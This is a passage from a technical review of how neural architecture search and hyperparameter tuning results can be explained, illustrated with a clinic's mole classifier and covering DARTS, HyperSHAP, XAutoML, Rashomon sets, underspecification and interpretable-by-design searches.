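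Instead of choosing operations by their scores, Wang and colleagues removed each operation from the supernet in turn and kept the one whose removal reduced accuracy the most. This lowered the average test error on CIFAR-10 from 3.00% to 2.61%. Some of the gain came from retraining the supernet between decisions, since the same retraining with the original scores gave 2.85%. The 3.00% is also for a faster version of DARTS, and Liu and colleagues' slower version had already reached 2.76%. A more telling result came from a run that held all the scores equal throughout and selected operations only by removal. Its error was 2.87%, so the scores contributed little to the search. *Connection Sensitivity Matters for Training-free DARTS* (2021) also treats the scores as unreliable.

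The removal test is a better way to explain why an operation is in the network, because it measures how much worse the supernet performs without it. But it is weak evidence of how much the operation matters in the final network, which the builder trains after discarding the supernet.

### Fast learners win early comparisons

Other searches are biased too. In *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, Shu, Wang and Cai (2019) compared the cells from five well-known searches: NASNet, AmoebaNet, ENAS, DARTS and SNAS. They measured a cell's depth by its longest path from input to output, and its width by how many intermediate nodes connect directly to the cell's inputs. All five cells were close to the widest and shallowest that their search spaces allowed. The DARTS cell has a depth of 3 (the minimum is 2) and a width of 3.5 nodes (the maximum is 4).

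To find out why a search returns the cells it does, Shu and colleagues rewired the cells at random and trained the results. The original DARTS cell learned fastest, and its variants learned more slowly the deeper and narrower they were. At ten times the usual learning rate, one of the deeper variants failed to train. Changing the operations but not the wiring barely affected the speed. The researchers traced the advantage of wide, shallow cells to a smoother loss and less noisy gradients, and proved a version of this for simplified cells with only linear operations.

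Learning speed matters because these searches compare candidates before training has finished. DARTS adjusts its scores while the ordinary weights are still changing, and AmoebaNet's search trained each candidate for only a few passes over the data. A cell that learns quickly will score well at that stage even if a slower one would eventually overtake it.

After full training, some of the rewired cells overtook the originals, though none did for AmoebaNet. Shu and colleagues also rewired all five cells to make them as wide and shallow as possible. This lowered the error of every cell on CIFAR-100, but raised it for four of the five on CIFAR-10 and for all five on Tiny-ImageNet. For DARTS, the error went from 16.41% to 16.15% on CIFAR-100, from 2.67% to 2.73% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.58% to 31.33% on Tiny-ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 difference is small enough to be noise. Overall, the results give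 no reason to think that wide, shallow cells generalise better.

Shu and colleagues therefore plausibly explain why the searches preferred these cells. Their explanation would be stronger if the same searches returned deeper cells when every candidate was fully trained. If the clinic's supplier trained its 400 designs only briefly, the winning design may have come out ahead partly because it learned quickly.

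### Which parts of a cell matter

A cell that a search selects for a questionable reason can still be accurate. In *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022) investigated what makes a cell accurate. They examined the best and worst 5% of a public collection of more than 50,000 architectures from the DARTS space, which were produced by random sampling and more than ten search methods.

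One way to measure an operation's importance in a cell is to compare the cell with every variant that differs only in using another operation there or in attaching one end of the connection to a different node. The operation's importance is the average accuracy of these variants minus the accuracy of the original. A value near zero means that almost any substitute would work about as well. The method adapts a common way of explaining ordinary models, which scrambles one input variable and measures the effect on accuracy. Later methods address the similar question of which hyperparameters mattered in a search.

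Wan and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the accuracies because training every altered cell would have taken too much computation, and then trained some networks as a check. Each architecture had 16 operations across its two cells. In 30 of the best architectures, they had to disable an average of six low-importance operations before accuracy fell significantly. Disabling almost half of the operations, starting with the least important, lowered accuracy about as much as disabling the two most important.

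Only two sizes of separable convolution and the skip connection mattered much in the best architectures. Pooling rarely helped, and it was harmful in the worst architectures. The design of the reduction cell hardly mattered, since replacing it with a copy of the normal cell did not significantly change accuracy. Skip connections were the only operations whose exact position had a large effect. They helped when they formed a residual link, a shortcut that carries a cell's input past a convolution and adds it to the result. Of the top architectures, 98.5% had such a link, compared with about half expected by chance. Engineers had introduced residual links years earlier in ResNet, a hand-designed network.

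In the most convincing part of the study, Wan and colleagues used these findings to build new networks without a search. They filled in cells at random, except that skip connections had to run from both inputs to the first intermediate node and every other operation had to be a separable convolution. Two full-sized networks built this way had errors of 2.27% and 2.29% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.27% to 2.92% for nine published architectures retrained under the same conditions. The two networks also did about as well as the published ones on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs.

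In this search space, a winning cell is accurate largely because it has residual links and separable convolutions, and much of its remaining structure could have been different. Cells made under the two rules varied in depth and width, so the pattern that Shu and colleagues found helps explain why searches choose certain cells but does little to explain why those cells are accurate.

Both studies are now part of the field's history. They concern image classifiers built from repeated cells. By Wan and colleagues' count, nearly 80% of new search methods at three leading conferences were then tested at least partly on search spaces of such networks. The studies' tools remain useful elsewhere. Wan and colleagues reproduced most of their findings from 200 trained architectures, so the clinic's archive of 400 might be large enough for a similar analysis.

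### Predictors that mark the important parts

Later work has built this kind of explanation into performance predictors, models that estimate a design's accuracy from its structure so that the search can train fewer candidates. A recent example comes from Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CARL*. Their predictor gives each operation and connection a "critical" share and a "redundant" share, which add up to 1, and uses these to produce two separate lists of numbers describing the architecture. During training, it learns to:

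- rank architectures correctly from the critical list alone;
- predict the same average accuracy for every architecture from the redundant list alone;
- keep the ranking correct when it combines one architecture's critical list with another's redundant list.

The mixing is meant to prevent false inferences from small samples. If most of the accurate designs in a sample happen to contain a particular pooling operation, an ordinary predictor may learn to treat pooling as a sign of accuracy. CARL combines the same critical parts with many different others, which makes that mistake less likely.

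Ji and colleagues trained CARL on 0.5% of the architectures in the NAS-Bench-201 benchmark and had it rank the whole set. Its agreement with the true ranking was 0.656, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The next best predictor reached 0.590. CARL's score fell to 0.601 without the last two training aims, so separating the parts seems to improve the predictions.

The evidence for CARL's interpretability is weaker, consisting of diagrams in which darker lines mark more important operations. The critical parts of good architectures are mostly convolutions, while those of bad ones are mostly average pooling, which agrees with what Wan and colleagues found. A better test would check whether changing the operation CARL rates highest lowers accuracy more than changing one it rates low. This would require no new training, because NAS-Bench-201 already contains the accuracy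 of every architecture in its search space. Ji and colleagues describe their method as causal, but it swaps lists of numbers inside the predictor, and they don't train any network that combines the swapped parts.

Some searches now use a language model to propose designs and explain the results. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) instructs the model to explain why each architectural change helped or hurt. These explanations would need the same kind of testing.

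### Whether searched networks are harder to interpret

The reason a search returned a network can be hard to explain without the network being harder to interpret than one designed by hand, though people often conflate the two. If a search happened to return ResNet, it might be unclear why, but the network would be exactly as interpretable as the one engineers designed. Knowing why a designer chose an architecture also doesn't explain what the trained weights do. ResNet50 was designed by hand, and it has the neuron that responds to both lipstick and wild boars.

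No known study directly compares the interpretability of searched and hand-designed networks. Several studies rank vision models by interpretability, but for other purposes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counts the human concepts, such as "bus", that have at least one matching unit in a network. A unit matches a concept if the image area where it is active overlaps enough with the area people labelled. ResNet ranked first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, all of them hand-designed. VGG ranked first when the researchers divided the count by the number of units, so the ranking depends on the measure. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of ResNet's units overlap by more than 4% with any concept. It adds that the method does not show whether the network uses these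 units for the concepts they match.

Tests with people avoid some of these problems. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected more than 130,000 judgements about 767 units in nine models chosen to study the effect of scale. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) asked people to predict where a feature would be active in a new image and to describe what it represented. General-purpose "foundation" models scored lower than models of the same size trained on labelled images. Training may therefore matter as much as architecture, and a fair comparison of searched and hand-designed networks would have to train both in the same way.

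The largest study, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), replaced human judges with an automatic score and reports that the score agrees well with human measurements. The project's website, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, gives results for more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable units. If searches produce more accurate networks, this trend is a weak reason to expect those networks to be harder to interpret. It is weak partly because *Capability ≠ Interpretability* found no link between interpretability and task performance among its six models. The website's page of visualizations also shows that the average scores of the 835 models differed little, except at the two ends of the ranking.

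Wan and colleagues found that the important parts of searched cells resemble those of hand-designed networks, which suggests that the difference between the two may be small. But searched cells also contain irregular wiring and operations that contribute little, and an analyst would have to examine these before ruling them out.

The supplier could test whether a hand-designed network would be easier to interpret than its own classifier. It would train a hand-designed network of similar size and accuracy on the same mole photographs, and train both networks from several random starts so that chance differences did not decide the result. It could then compare how well people predict where each network's features will be active in new photographs. Without such a test, the clinic has good reason to ask how the supplier chose the design, but no evidence that a ResNet would be easier to interpret.

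## Explaining which settings mattered in an automated search

Automated searches often choose hyperparameters as well as an architecture, so the supplier's program may also have tuned settings such as the learning rate and batch size. Several methods use the search's archive, or log, to estimate how much each hyperparameter mattered. These methods address one of the four levels that Lindauer and colleagues distinguish, the AutoML system's choices for one task.

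Suppose the supplier tuned two hyperparameters of the mole classifier, the learning rate and weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at every update). Suppose it then measured the accuracy of all four combinations of default and tuned values.

| | Default weight decay | Tuned weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Default learning rate | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tuned learning rate | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Tuning both raises accuracy by 0.10, but the separate gains of 0.06 and 0.01 add up to only 0.07. The methods differ in what they do with the other 0.03. (The example assumes that the best value of each hyperparameter is the same whether or not the other changes.)

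### Partial dependence, functional ANOVA and ablation

A partial dependence plot shows accuracy at each value of one hyperparameter, averaged over the values of all the others. In the example, accuracy rises from 0.805 to 0.88 in the plot for learning rate and from 0.83 to 0.855 in the plot for weight decay. The plots are easy to read, but averaging hides the interaction between the two hyperparameters. Tuning the learning rate adds 0.06 under default weight decay and 0.09 under tuned weight decay, but the plot shows only the average gain of 0.075.

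Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) divides the variance in accuracy across all configurations into a part for each hyperparameter alone and a part for each combination of hyperparameters. If the four configurations in the table are equally likely, the learning rate accounts for 87% of the variance, weight decay for 10% and their interaction for 3%.

These shares depend on the range of values the supplier allowed. Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) show this in *HyperSHAP* with an invented example. One hyperparameter has two possible values and another has m + 1, and each adds one point to the score when it has its best value. Across random configurations, the variances of their contributions are 1/4 and m/(m + 1)². If the second has ten possible values, the variances are 0.25 and 0.09, so the first looks nearly three times as important although both can add the same amount to the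 score. The second has the lower variance because a random configuration rarely has the best of ten values.

Ablation compares the default configuration with the winning one by switching hyperparameters one at a time to their winning values and recording the accuracy after each change. If the supplier switches the learning rate first, it accounts for 0.06 of the accuracy gain and weight decay for 0.04. In the opposite order, weight decay accounts for 0.01 and the learning rate for 0.09. Both accounts are correct, but if the supplier reports only one, the reader cannot see how much the result depends on the order the supplier chose.

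### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payout among the players who earned it. It removes the dependence on order by averaging each setting's contribution over every order in which the settings can be changed. The learning rate gets (0.06 + 0.09)/2 = 0.075 and weight decay gets (0.04 + 0.01)/2 = 0.025. These add up to the whole gain of 0.10.

For n hyperparameters, the Shapley value of hyperparameter i is:

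φ(i) = Σ_T [ν(T ∪ {i}) − ν(T)] / (n · C(n−1, |T|))

T runs over every group of hyperparameters that leaves out i, including the empty group, and ν(T) is the accuracy when the supplier tunes the hyperparameters in T and leaves the rest at their defaults. C(n−1, |T|) is the number of these groups that are the same size as T. With two hyperparameters, there are two groups, and each gets a weight of one half.

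The interaction is the gain from tuning both hyperparameters minus the sum of their separate gains: 0.90 − 0.86 − 0.81 + 0.80 = 0.03. The Shapley value splits this equally, giving 0.06 + 0.015 for the learning rate and 0.01 + 0.015 for weight decay. An interaction can also be negative. If tuning both had reached only 0.86, the interaction would have been −0.01, meaning the two hyperparameters partly substitute for each other.

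The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total gain, hyperparameters that contribute equally get equal scores, a hyperparameter that never changes the accuracy gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each. These conditions are reasonable, but splitting the interaction equally can still mislead people. An engineer who has time to tune only weight decay should expect a gain of 0.01, not 0.025, so the interaction is worth reporting as well.

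### What HyperSHAP measures

HyperSHAP calculates Shapley values and interactions for several different questions. The formula stays the same, and only the meaning of ν(T) changes:

- For ablation, ν(T) is the accuracy when the group T has the winner's values and the rest have their defaults.
- For sensitivity, it is the variance in accuracy as the values in T change at random. Functional ANOVA uses this quantity.
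- For tunability, it is the best accuracy that anyone could reach by tuning only T.
- For optimiser bias, it is how far a particular search program falls short of that best accuracy when it tunes only T.

A fifth version combines any of these across several datasets.

For judging whether tuning is worthwhile, tunability is a better measure than sensitivity. In the invented case, both hyperparameters get a tunability score of 1, or zero if the default is already the best configuration. Their sensitivity scores are the same either way. Tunability scores are never negative, because tuning an extra hyperparameter can never lower the best reachable accuracy.

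Calculating tunability exactly would take a separate search for each group of hyperparameters, which means 128 searches for seven hyperparameters and 1,024 for ten. Wever and colleagues avoid these searches by using a surrogate, a fast statistical model like the one a Bayesian optimiser fits. They draw 10,000 random configurations, reset the hyperparameters outside the group being evaluated to their defaults, and take the best predicted accuracy. When they drew 1,000 or fewer configurations, the explanations were unstable and contained complicated interactions that shrank as they drew more. The calculation took about six minutes per dataset with seven hyperparameters and about eight and a half hours with ten.

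In the version published in 2026, Wever and colleagues prove that if the surrogate's predictions are wrong by at most ε, the Shapley values are wrong by at most 2ε. This guarantee may not be very useful when the differences are small. If a surrogate for the mole classifier had errors of up to 0.02, weight decay's score could be wrong by 0.04, which is more than the score itself.

### HyperSHAP's experiments

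The experiments used four benchmarks of tuning results for neural networks and random forests, with 4 to 10 hyperparameters each. In one experiment, on a tuned configuration of a transformer language model, ablation attributed most of the improvement to the initial learning rate. Tunability gave the learning rate and the optimiser's momentum equal importance, with a negative interaction between them. The search had improved the model by changing the learning rate, but changing momentum could have helped about as much. An engineer who saw only the ablation might wrongly conclude that momentum didn't matter.

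Interactions among up to three hyperparameters were enough to reproduce the results for every group almost perfectly (R² close to 1). This is encouraging because few people could understand an interaction among seven hyperparameters.

To test whether the explanations could reveal optimiser bias, the team built two deliberately flawed search programs. One tuned each hyperparameter separately, and the explanations showed that it missed interactions. The other could not change weight decay, the most important hyperparameter for that dataset, and the explanations showed a clear shortfall for weight decay. However, the team knew what to look for, and an unplanned flaw might be harder to recognise.

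The most practical test compared HyperSHAP with functional ANOVA. For each dataset, Wever and colleagues took the two hyperparameters that each method ranked highest and ran a new search over only those two. The searches based on HyperSHAP's tunability scores generally reached higher accuracy sooner, although the researchers describe the choices as "not always perfect". The test favours HyperSHAP because tunability measures the gain from tuning, while functional ANOVA is designed to measure variance.

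The two methods never picked the same pair of settings on the nine datasets for which the preprint lists their choices, and on two of those datasets the pairs had no setting in common. A statement such as "batch size and momentum mattered most" therefore means little unless the supplier also gives the method, the default configuration and the range of values.

### Why search logs mislead

A search program looks for good configurations, so it runs most of its trials on them. Its log is therefore a poor sample of the whole space, and averages over the log can be misleading.

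Suppose a low learning rate gives the mole classifier an accuracy of 0.80 whatever the weight decay, while a high learning rate gives 0.88 with strong weight decay and 0.60 with weak. If both levels of weight decay are equally common, the high learning rate averages 0.74 and looks worse. But the search soon stops combining high learning rates with weak weight decay. If 90 of its 100 trials at the high learning rate use strong weight decay, the high learning rate averages 0.852 and looks better. The average from the search log mostly reflects the configurations the search tried most often, and someone who used it to choose a learning rate for weak weight decay could lose 20 points of accuracy.

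A surrogate can fill in the missing configurations, but it is trained on few examples of them. Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, warn that Bayesian optimisation can bias these plots because it favours promising regions. They propose dividing the space into sub-regions and drawing more reliable plots for the relevant ones. In the example, one plot would show that a high learning rate adds 0.08 under strong weight decay, and another that it subtracts 0.20 under weak weight decay. The first would be based on 90 trials at the high learning rate and the second on only 10, so the supplier should trust the first much more.

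Dividing the space may be enough for some questions, although it does not supply the missing data. Lindauer and colleagues describe the bias as a problem at least for analyses of the whole configuration space. An engineer who wants to know why the winner beat similar configurations needs only the region the search explored well. Watanabe and colleagues' version of functional ANOVA also measures importance within a chosen part of the space.

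HyperSHAP samples configurations at random, so the search program no longer determines which ones enter the calculation. This solves only part of the problem, because a surrogate fitted to a biased log could still make poor predictions for configurations the search rarely tried. Most of the HyperSHAP experiments used surrogates supplied with the benchmarks, so they are only indirect evidence about a log like the clinic's.

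Wever and colleagues examined the surrogate model inside SMAC, a Bayesian optimiser, at four points during a search of 6,000 trials. After 60 trials, the number of layers already appeared important in the model, but so did many large and uncertain interactions. The importance of batch size became visible only by 1,500 trials, so an explanation based on 400 trials could have missed it on that dataset.

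When only a few hyperparameters are in question, a simpler remedy is for the supplier to train the missing configurations. Two hyperparameters, each with a default and a tuned value, require four networks, preferably with several random starts each. The supplier could also reserve part of the next search for randomly chosen configurations, which would take some computing time but give later explanations a fairer sample.

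### XAutoML and its users

*XAutoML* (Zöller, Titov and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that displays the results of a finished search inside JupyterLab, a programming environment that many data scientists use. A leaderboard lists the candidate models. For each one, the user can inspect its errors, a decision tree that approximates its predictions, the importance of each input variable, and the importance of each hyperparameter according to functional ANOVA. Other views replay the search and show how much of the search space it covered. The tool works with five AutoML libraries, but only for classification of tabular data, so the clinic could not load its image classifier.

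Before building it, the team interviewed 36 people: 16 data scientists, 11 domain experts (such as healthcare staff) and 9 AutoML researchers. Each person ranked 24 kinds of information by importance for trusting AutoML. Nearly everyone put the model's performance first, and explanations of its behaviour came second. Domain experts cared significantly less than AutoML researchers about how the search chose hyperparameters and which values the model had. The groups did not differ significantly on 16 of the 24 kinds.

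The same 36 people later tried the finished tool, XAutoML. They first looked at an AutoML system's usual output in a notebook, then used XAutoML on the same results. After each, they rated the same statements from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Notebook | XAutoML |
|---|---|---|
| I have enough information to decide whether to use the model | 2.43 | 4.26 |
| I understand what the model does | 3.03 | 4.34 |
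| I have an idea what happened during the search | 2.74 | 3.71 |
| I would trust a model built by AutoML | 2.77 | 4.00 |

Understanding of the search improved least. The average rating rose from 2.88 to 4.19 among participants with machine-learning expertise, but only from 2.84 to 3.37 among those with domain expertise. Participants who knew little about machine learning usually said they lacked the background to follow the search or were not interested in it.

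The ratings probably overstate what this design achieved. All participants saw the notebook first, and Zöller and colleagues acknowledge that simpler charts might have helped as much, since the study did not compare the design with another visual tool. They recruited participants through their own contacts, and a member of the team conducted each interview. More trust is also not necessarily good, since it may be misplaced.

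Participants' use of the tool is better evidence. They completed 96% of their assigned tasks, which required finding and reading information in the displays. Most domain experts quickly rejected the model that the AutoML system had recommended, after looking at its errors and the approximate decision tree. An AutoML researcher who replayed a search noticed in less than two minutes that it suddenly began to favour very short pipelines, and later traced this to a bug in the code. But many participants complained of too much information at first, and the confusion usually took about 40 minutes to pass.

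### Whether practitioners want these explanations

In interview and survey studies, people consistently want more transparency from AutoML. Zöller and colleagues review several studies in which data scientists distrusted AutoML systems, mainly because they could not see how the systems worked or why the final model behaved as it did. Some refused to be accountable for a model they did not understand. Participants also asked which other models a search had tried and how it chose among them. Lindauer and colleagues cite studies by Hasebrook and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues in which practitioners wanted tools to optimize for more than accuracy, including how easy the model is to understand.

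It is less clear that users want to know which hyperparameters mattered. People often measure this to narrow the next search, and Lindauer and colleagues cite Zöller and colleagues as finding that users need to adapt the search space after earlier runs. However, participants in the evaluation of XAutoML showed no interest in refining the search space. Most of those with machine-learning expertise saw AutoML as a source of baselines to improve by hand. Most participants had never used AutoML, so regular users might answer differently.

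### Explanations for the whole workflow

In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) argue that explanations should cover every stage of an analysis. Their framework has six components: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, the model's quality, and the channel that communicates the explanation. They list 112 questions that domain experts, data analysts and data scientists might ask, and propose that a language-model agent adapt the answers to each user.

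Three of the five authors work for JADBio, which sells an AutoML product, and the other two work for the Honda Research Institute. JADBio automates whole analyses, so it could benefit if buyers came to expect explanations of them. The question bank is no less useful as a checklist, but an independent group would be better placed to judge which products satisfy it.

Paterakis and colleagues report critical gaps in the coverage of current tools, and a review of AutoML software by Zöller and colleagues describes some that concern the learning process. Commercial products often do not show which hyperparameters a model has, which values the search could choose from, or how the search proceeded, so users cannot find out whether the program considered a plausible alternative. The clinic could ask the supplier for this information, which takes almost no effort to record.

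It is harder to establish why the program chose each successive configuration. XAutoML reconstructs the search from the models the search evaluated, so users can only make an educated guess about how the optimiser made its choices. It also explains a search only after the search has finished, so it can't help users decide whether to stop one early.

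## Equally accurate models with different explanations

The supplier's search tried 400 designs and returned one network. If that network classified 90.0% of the held-out photographs correctly, several others probably reached at least 89.5%, and no doctor would have noticed the difference. But those others might refer different patients, or refer the same patients for different reasons. An explanation of the chosen network therefore covers only one of several that the supplier could equally well have delivered.

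### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set is the set of models whose performance on a task is within a stated margin of the best one. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime, and *Can we Agree?* (2023) credits the statistician Leo Breiman with bringing it into statistics in 2001. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, define the set as:

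R_ε = {h ∈ H : M(h) ≥ M(h₀) − ε}

Here H is the collection of candidate models, M measures performance, h₀ is the best model and ε is the tolerance. If the clinic's best network has an accuracy of 0.90 and the tolerance is 0.01, the set contains every candidate with an accuracy of at least 0.89.

A sensible tolerance depends on how precisely the supplier can measure accuracy. With 1,000 held-out photographs, an accuracy of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.009, so the test can barely distinguish 0.90 from 0.89. Finding every model in the set is usually impractical, and *Can we Agree?* notes that researchers sample the candidates instead. A search archive can serve as a sample, but it is biased.

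Equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same case, which is called predictive multiplicity. They can also show procedural multiplicity, meaning that they compute their predictions differently, even if the predictions are identical.

Equally accurate models can disagree on many predictions. Two networks that each misclassify 100 of 1,000 photographs will disagree on 200 of them if they have no errors in common. Researchers use two measures of this disagreement. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one near-best model disagrees with the best model, and discrepancy is the largest share on which any single near-best model disagrees with it. If one alternative disagrees with the clinic's network on 40 photographs and another on 30 different ones, the ambiguity is 7% and the discrepancy 4%. For those 70 patients, the referral depends on which network the supplier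 delivered. Both measures are zero for models that always make the same predictions, even if their internal workings differ.

### Two identical input variables

The simplest case of procedural multiplicity has two input variables. Suppose the clinic also has a risk score based on patient records, and each record contains two measurements of a mole's diameter, x₁ from the nurse and x₂ from the software. The two are equal in every training record. The table compares three models, using the value-times-gradient attribution described earlier.

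| Model | Output for x₁ = x₂ = 1 | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ | Output for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2x₂ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The models make the same predictions on every record, so no amount of data of this kind could be used to choose between them. Each attribution is correct for its own model, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the first model that the nurse's measurement is informative about moles and the software's is not.

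A training setting may determine which model the supplier gets. Weight decay favours the model that uses both variables, because its squared weights add up to 2, compared with 4 for each of the others. Without weight decay, the result depends on the random starting weights. The difference could matter to a patient, because the three models no longer agree if the software fails and records a diameter of zero (last column of the table).

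Variables in real datasets are seldom exact copies of each other, but many contain overlapping information. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the redundancy among a dataset's input variables indicates how far the explanations of similarly accurate models can diverge. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are highly redundant, so there is reason to expect the same problem in the clinic's heat maps.

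### Underspecification

The failed software is an example of underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied at scale in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Because the pipeline selects only on that performance, its choice among these models is arbitrary, and they may behave differently when conditions change.

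Underspecification differs from a fault that the data cause in every model. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. Because the ink carried information about the diagnosis, the most accurate model on that data had to use it, and retraining would have produced the same fault. In an underspecified pipeline, a model that ignores the shortcut can be just as accurate on the held-out data, and retraining might produce such a model.

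To detect underspecification, the team trained the same pipeline repeatedly while changing only something arbitrary, such as the random seed, and then gave the resulting models stress tests. They used three kinds, which the clinic could adapt:

- A stratified test compares accuracy across groups, such as patients with lighter and darker skin.
- A shifted test uses data from changed conditions, such as a new camera.
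- A contrastive test alters a single input, for instance by editing a ruler out of a photograph, and checks whether the output changes.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports underspecification in every application it examined, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Models with equal held-out accuracy scored differently on stress tests, which measure performance under new conditions. Harder conditions alone would have lowered all the scores by about the same amount. The results also suggest that requiring better behaviour need not reduce held-out accuracy.

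### What an automated search leaves out

An automated search varies much more than the random seed, so it may train dozens of near-best models, but it usually reports only one. Woźnica and colleagues argue that reporting a single model gives the false impression that only one solution is correct, especially to users who know little about machine learning. They know of no AutoML system that warns users how much the explanations of its near-best models differ. Because these explanations differ, someone who wants a particular one can select a model that provides it.

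Sharma and colleagues measured how often the explanations differ. On each of 23 tabular datasets, they trained a random forest with default settings as a baseline and ran the AutoML system auto-sklearn for one hour. They ranked each model's input variables by SHAP values, which apply the Shapley value to a model's inputs. They checked whether the baseline's most important variable was still among the top three in the models more accurate than the baseline. It was in all of those models on about a third of the datasets, and in almost none of them on a similar share. Even the direction of an effect varied on a heart disease dataset, where several of the more accurate models associated greater height with lower risk, while others associated it with higher risk or showed no linear relationship.

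These results show that explanations vary, but they probably overstate the variation among equally accurate models, because the comparison included every model that beat the baseline, no matter by how much. Where the baseline's most important variable is unimportant in almost all the better models, the baseline may have been wrong about that variable.

Woźnica and colleagues set their tolerance relative to the best model, which is a fairer test. They ran two AutoML systems, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets and compared the variable rankings of the near-best models. Their score for disagreement is:

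1 − (largest share of near-best models that place the same variable among their k most important)

A score of 0.6 means that even the most widely shared variable is in the top k of only 40% of the models. With a small tolerance, AutoGluon's scores were close to zero on most datasets. H2O's scores were noticeably higher and varied more, and its models also disagreed more in their predictions. The choice of AutoML system can therefore affect how much a user should trust one model's explanation.

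The reason for the gap is less certain. Woźnica and colleagues attribute it to the models each system builds, since AutoGluon's near-best sets mix several kinds of tree-based model while H2O's consist mainly of one kind. But they had to limit H2O to 20 models because of memory errors. They also measured importance differently, using a ranking based on weights for H2O's neural networks and the effect of scrambling each variable for AutoGluon. Some of the disagreement among H2O's models could come from this change of method. A score of zero requires agreement on only one variable, so the models may differ considerably. If every model had diameter in its top three and no two agreed on the other two places, the score would still be zero.

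A search log makes a better explanation possible because the alternative models are already trained. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek, 2025) combines the partial dependence plots of all the near-best models from an AutoML run and shows how widely they spread. A doctor could then see whether the models agree that risk rises with diameter. The spread is more informative than the average, since a flat average could mean that diameter has no effect or that half the curves slope up and half slope down. Cavus and colleagues developed the method for predicting quantities rather than classes, and they ran each search for only 360 seconds. On some datasets the search found very few near-best models, which may mean that few exist or that the search had too little time to find them.

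### Choosing the more readable model

When many models are equally accurate, the supplier can choose the one that people understand best and lose almost no accuracy. This requires a way to score how readable a network is, and a search that uses the score.

Suppose four of the clinic's designs have these accuracies and readability scores.

| Design | Accuracy | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.2 |
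| B | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.7 |

B is better than C in both respects, so there is no reason to choose C. A, B and D form the Pareto front because no design improves on any of them in one respect without being worse in the other. With a tolerance of 0.01, only A and B are in the Rashomon set, and the supplier would choose B.

A search can instead add the two objectives into one score, with a weight on readability. A weight of 0.01 selects A, 0.05 selects B and 1 selects D. The supplier would have to fix the weight before knowing how much it would reduce accuracy, whereas a front shows the available compromises first.

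Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, searched for such a front among the 15,625 architectures of NAS-Bench-201. Their program trains a generation of random designs, favours those on or near the front, combines and mutates them to produce the next generation, and repeats. The second objective is a score they call introspectability:

I = average over all pairs of classes (c, k) of [1 − cos(Φ̄_c, Φ̄_k)]

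Φ̄_c is the list of all the network's activations, averaged over the images of class c. The score is high when different classes produce clearly different patterns of activation.

On CIFAR-10, a search for accuracy alone reached a best accuracy of 87.7% and a best introspectability of 0.328. A search for both accuracy and introspectability reached 87.9% and 0.552. On a small version of ImageNet with 120 classes, searching for both lowered the best accuracy from 47.8% to 47.3% and raised the best introspectability only from 0.301 to 0.317. The best accuracy and the best introspectability came from different networks. Accurate networks tended to have more convolutions, while introspectable networks tended to have more pooling.

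Carmichael and colleagues say that this trade-off seems to contradict Rudin's view that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, though they add that her argument compares different classes of model. The two positions are compatible in any case, because a front can slope steeply overall and still contain a much more readable model within a point of the best, such as B in the example. The clinic only has to consider the part of the front within its tolerance.

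### Building readability into the search space

Another approach searches only among networks that have a readable part and scores them on accuracy. *Neural Architecture Search for Explainable Networks* (Li and King, 2023) does this with a system called NASXNet. Every candidate network ends in a prototype layer, which compares patches of the input image with prototypes, each tied to a patch of a training image. The network adds up the similarity scores to choose a class. For example, a doctor might learn that the network referred a mole because its lower edge resembles the edge of a mole in a training image.

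A version of the DARTS search produces the layers that turn an image into comparable patches. Li and King first run the search with an ordinary classification layer, then train it together with the prototypes, and finally remove it so that the prediction depends only on the prototypes. In their experiments, training did not converge without the first two stages.

The table compares NASXNet with EfficientNet-B6, a conventional network, and with ProtoPNet, an earlier prototype method, here built on EfficientNet-B6. It gives accuracy in per cent on two sets of everyday images (CIFAR), one of bird species (CUB) and one of car models.

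| Dataset | EfficientNet-B6 | ProtoPNet | NASXNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.03 | 95.88 | 97.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.21 | 74.93 | 75.10 |
| CUB-200-2011 | 83.32 | 79.25 | 82.42 |
| Stanford Cars | 93.13 | 88.98 | 91.24 |

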